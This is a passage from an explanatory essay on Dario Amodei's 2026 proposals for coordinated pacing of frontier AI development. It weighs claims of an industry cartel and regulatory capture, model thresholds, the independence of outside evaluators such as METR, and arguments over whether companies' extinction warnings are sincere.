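| Slow to half pace | Continue at full pace | It disappears after eight months |
| Slow to half pace | Slow to half pace | It grows to eight months, the time followers now need to reach the leaders' present level |
| Wait at a set level of capability until they meet safety conditions | Continue to the same level, then meet the same conditions | It shrinks, and disappears if the leaders are still waiting when the followers arrive |

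In practice, followers might also slow down if the leaders released nothing new, because they learn from the leaders' models. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying Claude. The gap may also be smaller than four months. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that scored 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

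Still, a pact among the leading companies alone would protect them poorly, because other companies could catch up. It would have to cover those companies too, and Amodei's essay gives critics some reason to think he wants this. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but the leaders could not keep their advantage for long if the others were free to continue at full speed.

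But a sincere safety advocate would also want the pact to cover the followers, because slowing the leaders does little good if somebody else builds an equally dangerous system four months later. Since a cartel and a safety plan both need wide coverage to work, the form of the limit is better evidence of which one the pact is. If everyone must slow down by the same proportion, the leaders keep their advantage and even gain time, as the third row of the table shows, whereas a limit that applies only above a certain level of capability lets the followers catch up to that level.

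In late November Amodei proposed a limit of the second kind. A government agency would block models that were too capable for the safeguards their developers had in place. This is better for followers than a speed limit on everybody. The large exception is developers of open-weight models, who might never be able to meet the conditions because users can remove the safeguards.

American law also cannot slow down training in China. Hot Air's columnist complains that the plan would be useless because Chinese developers would ignore it, and that it would shut their models out of the market. Both could be true only if Congress restricted the use of Chinese models in the United States. Amodei's principles contain no such restriction, but requiring approval for every advanced model could have a similar effect, since Chinese companies are unlikely to give American evaluators access. He also supports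 bills to restrict China's access to chips, which would slow some of Anthropic's competitors whatever his reasons.

### A federal agency that could block models

In August, before the September essay, Sacks attacked the idea of a federal testing body as a "DMV for AI", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The DMV is the office where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks said Amodei and Hassabis were behind a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He thought it would really be a new government regulator, that models would wait in line for its tests, and that China would win as a result.

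The charge of regulatory capture fits this plan better than it fitted SB 53 when Sacks made it in 2025. That law mostly requires disclosure, whereas an agency that approves models controls who may sell them, as Altman's licensing agency would have done. Amodei had already compared his preferred regulator to the one that certifies aircraft, in June. On 30 November he published a second essay, which would give officials more power still. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes five principles for legislation:

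- Companies would assess the risks of a new advanced model before training it or using it internally.
- The government, or testers it had licensed, would examine these models and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

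The five do not include an antitrust waiver. By December the proposal looked much more like ordinary regulation and much less like a pact between companies. That made regulatory capture a more reasonable worry, and "cartel" was no longer as accurate a word for the proposal.

Whether requiring companies to wait for approval would help the incumbents depends on which companies have to wait. A rule that applied only to the most advanced models would delay Anthropic and OpenAI first. Sacks argued on 30 November that Anthropic's proposed threshold would cover far more than those models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his complaint that the threshold was 10^25 computing operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models now require. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than Anthropic's proposal.

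Sacks's figure is right, but it may be only part of the rule. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June applied only to developers that also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Those terms would exempt an ordinary start-up. But Hot Air reproduces a claim that the sample bill Anthropic circulated in Congress defined advanced models by computing power alone. The text of the bill would show whether Anthropic left out the financial conditions. If it did, its assurances to small companies were misleading.

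The research-spending condition would close the gap that SB 53 leaves for developers without revenue. But it would do so by covering well-funded newcomers, the companies most likely to challenge Anthropic.

Erickson, a conservative columnist, argued that audits have a fixed cost, which favours large companies, whereas legal liability depends on how much harm a product does and so costs the biggest sellers most. He thought it telling that Amodei had asked for audits in September but not mentioned liability. Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column and had agreed with him about regulatory capture. Claude's agreement is not evidence, since language models can write persuasively for either side.

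His point about fixed costs is correct for any company the rules cover. But courts can award damages only after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Liability alone would do the least to deter a small developer with few assets, because it would have the least to lose.

In November Amodei said that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wanted states to stay free to pass stronger safety laws in most areas. This answers Erickson, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for SB 813, the California bill that would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. If a federal bill includes a similar defence, whether Anthropic accepts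 it will show which position the company holds.

The agency would also need limits. Under Amodei's plan, it could lengthen the waiting period substantially without a new law and set the capability thresholds at which its powers applied. Companies could contest its decisions through a defined procedure, which is a start. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, critics of the FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July, also worried that regulators could move the thresholds later. Requiring Congress to approve any large extension of the waiting period would let start-ups oppose it in public.

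### Whether the evaluators would be independent

Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as an example of the evaluators he meant. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". According to The American Conservative, which details the charge, METR says it takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law and now works at Anthropic. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in the company.

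If the magazine is right about the funding, these ties are close enough that METR should not be the only judge of Anthropic's safety. The ties are weaker evidence that METR would judge dishonestly. The magazine does not report how much of METR's budget the foundation provides, and an organisation that could easily replace the money would have little reason to please the donor. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack does not settle whether it would judge Anthropic honestly, because the investigation concerned OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. A critical report on Anthropic, published over the company's objections, would be much better evidence of METR's independence.

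The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This undermines Hot Air's claim that all the available auditors belong to Amodei's circle, but a contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to offend Anthropic. Critics have at least as much reason to worry about this contract as about METR's donors.

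The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent work for public authorities, and a bank cannot replace them with friendlier ones. His September plan did not clearly prevent AI companies from replacing their evaluators. In November he suggested that evaluators could come from the government or from private organisations licensed by it. A licensed evaluator would still need secure funding, freedom to publish its findings and some protection against dismissal by the company it was examining.

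Evaluators also need enough access to reach a judgement. Zvi, who supported the commitment, wrote after the second essay that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He was not trying to discredit AI safety, since he thinks Anthropic's precautions are inadequate.

### Alexander's defence of the warnings

Alexander (2026), a blogger with many readers among rationalists and effective altruists, defended the companies' warnings in October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He thought several versions of the charge were clearly false, including that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, to distract from present harms or to have their competitors banned. He argued that independent experts are just as worried, that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot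 would be "incredibly dumb".

He based the first reason partly on a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

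These results make it hard to argue that companies invented the fear. But the survey dates from 2024, and Alexander is only guessing that the figures would be higher today. People who present papers on AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts, which published the survey, has long had ties to the safety movement. Alexander also cites no comparable survey of company employees, so he has shown that many outsiders are worried but not that they are "just as concerned" as insiders. Researchers can also fear a catastrophe without supporting an antitrust waiver.

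Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. He says neither had a tie to a major AI company, but he also mentions that Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Hinton's resignation still helps the argument, because he gave up a job to speak. LeCun, who isn't worried, now runs an AI company, so a financial interest can go with either opinion.

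The evidence about the executives is stronger, at least for Amodei. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about the risks of superintelligence between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate to avoid an arms race. He held something like his present view four years before he had a company to protect. Altman also wrote about the danger of superhuman AI before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, but he has changed his mind about regulation so often that his early warnings are weak evidence of why he supports a slowdown now.

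Alexander's third reason is the least convincing, because a company can benefit from regulation without a plot. If it expects regulation anyway, it can sensibly try to get the rules that suit it best. A company looking for an advantage over start-ups would still take a great risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone, since the result might be a ban, such as the one in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar support.

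Alexander has a good answer to the claim that Amodei is pretending, but his evidence does not rule out a belief that is both sincere and convenient. Amodei wrote in September that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is a reasonable explanation, but in 2023 Anthropic was also trying to catch up with OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race by the time Amodei changed his mind. People often find an argument more persuasive once it favours them, and they rarely notice this.

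Even if Amodei is sincere, a badly designed pact would still raise prices and shut out newcomers. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still did not want the AI industry to police itself. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### The stock-market listing and the proposal in December 2026

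Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay, and some readers took it for marketing. The company listed on Nasdaq in November, and reports of its value range from about $1.5 trillion to almost $2 trillion. A reputation for caution could attract customers and investors, and so could the suggestion that its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. But a company trying to raise its value would not usually promise to develop its products more slowly. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

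The listing makes the promise harder to keep, because Amodei now has public shareholders who may object to every month of delay. It also gives him more reason to want a law that makes competitors wait too. As Il Foglio's commentator pointed out, a self-imposed restriction gives a company a competitive advantage only if the state extends it to rivals. But an honest company would ask for the same law, because without it, the company's caution would put it at a disadvantage in the market.

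Some of Anthropic's restraint has already set back its own work. It postponed the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making the next one more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Some people on X suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting this as a virtue. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right, which is a good argument for evaluators who can read the company's internal plans. Anthropic also released two new advanced models in November, so its customers have hardly noticed a slowdown.

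The wider proposal has made little progress with governments. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to exclude China. These refusals show that the companies have little power to arrange a joint slowdown by themselves. At the end of November, Amodei was still asking Congress for a law and Casar still calling for a ban instead.

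Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of some kind of bill. Anthropic has said it will postpone training again if its safety and security measures are not good enough by that month, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A second delay would be much more expensive than the first, with shareholders watching and no law to hold back its competitors.
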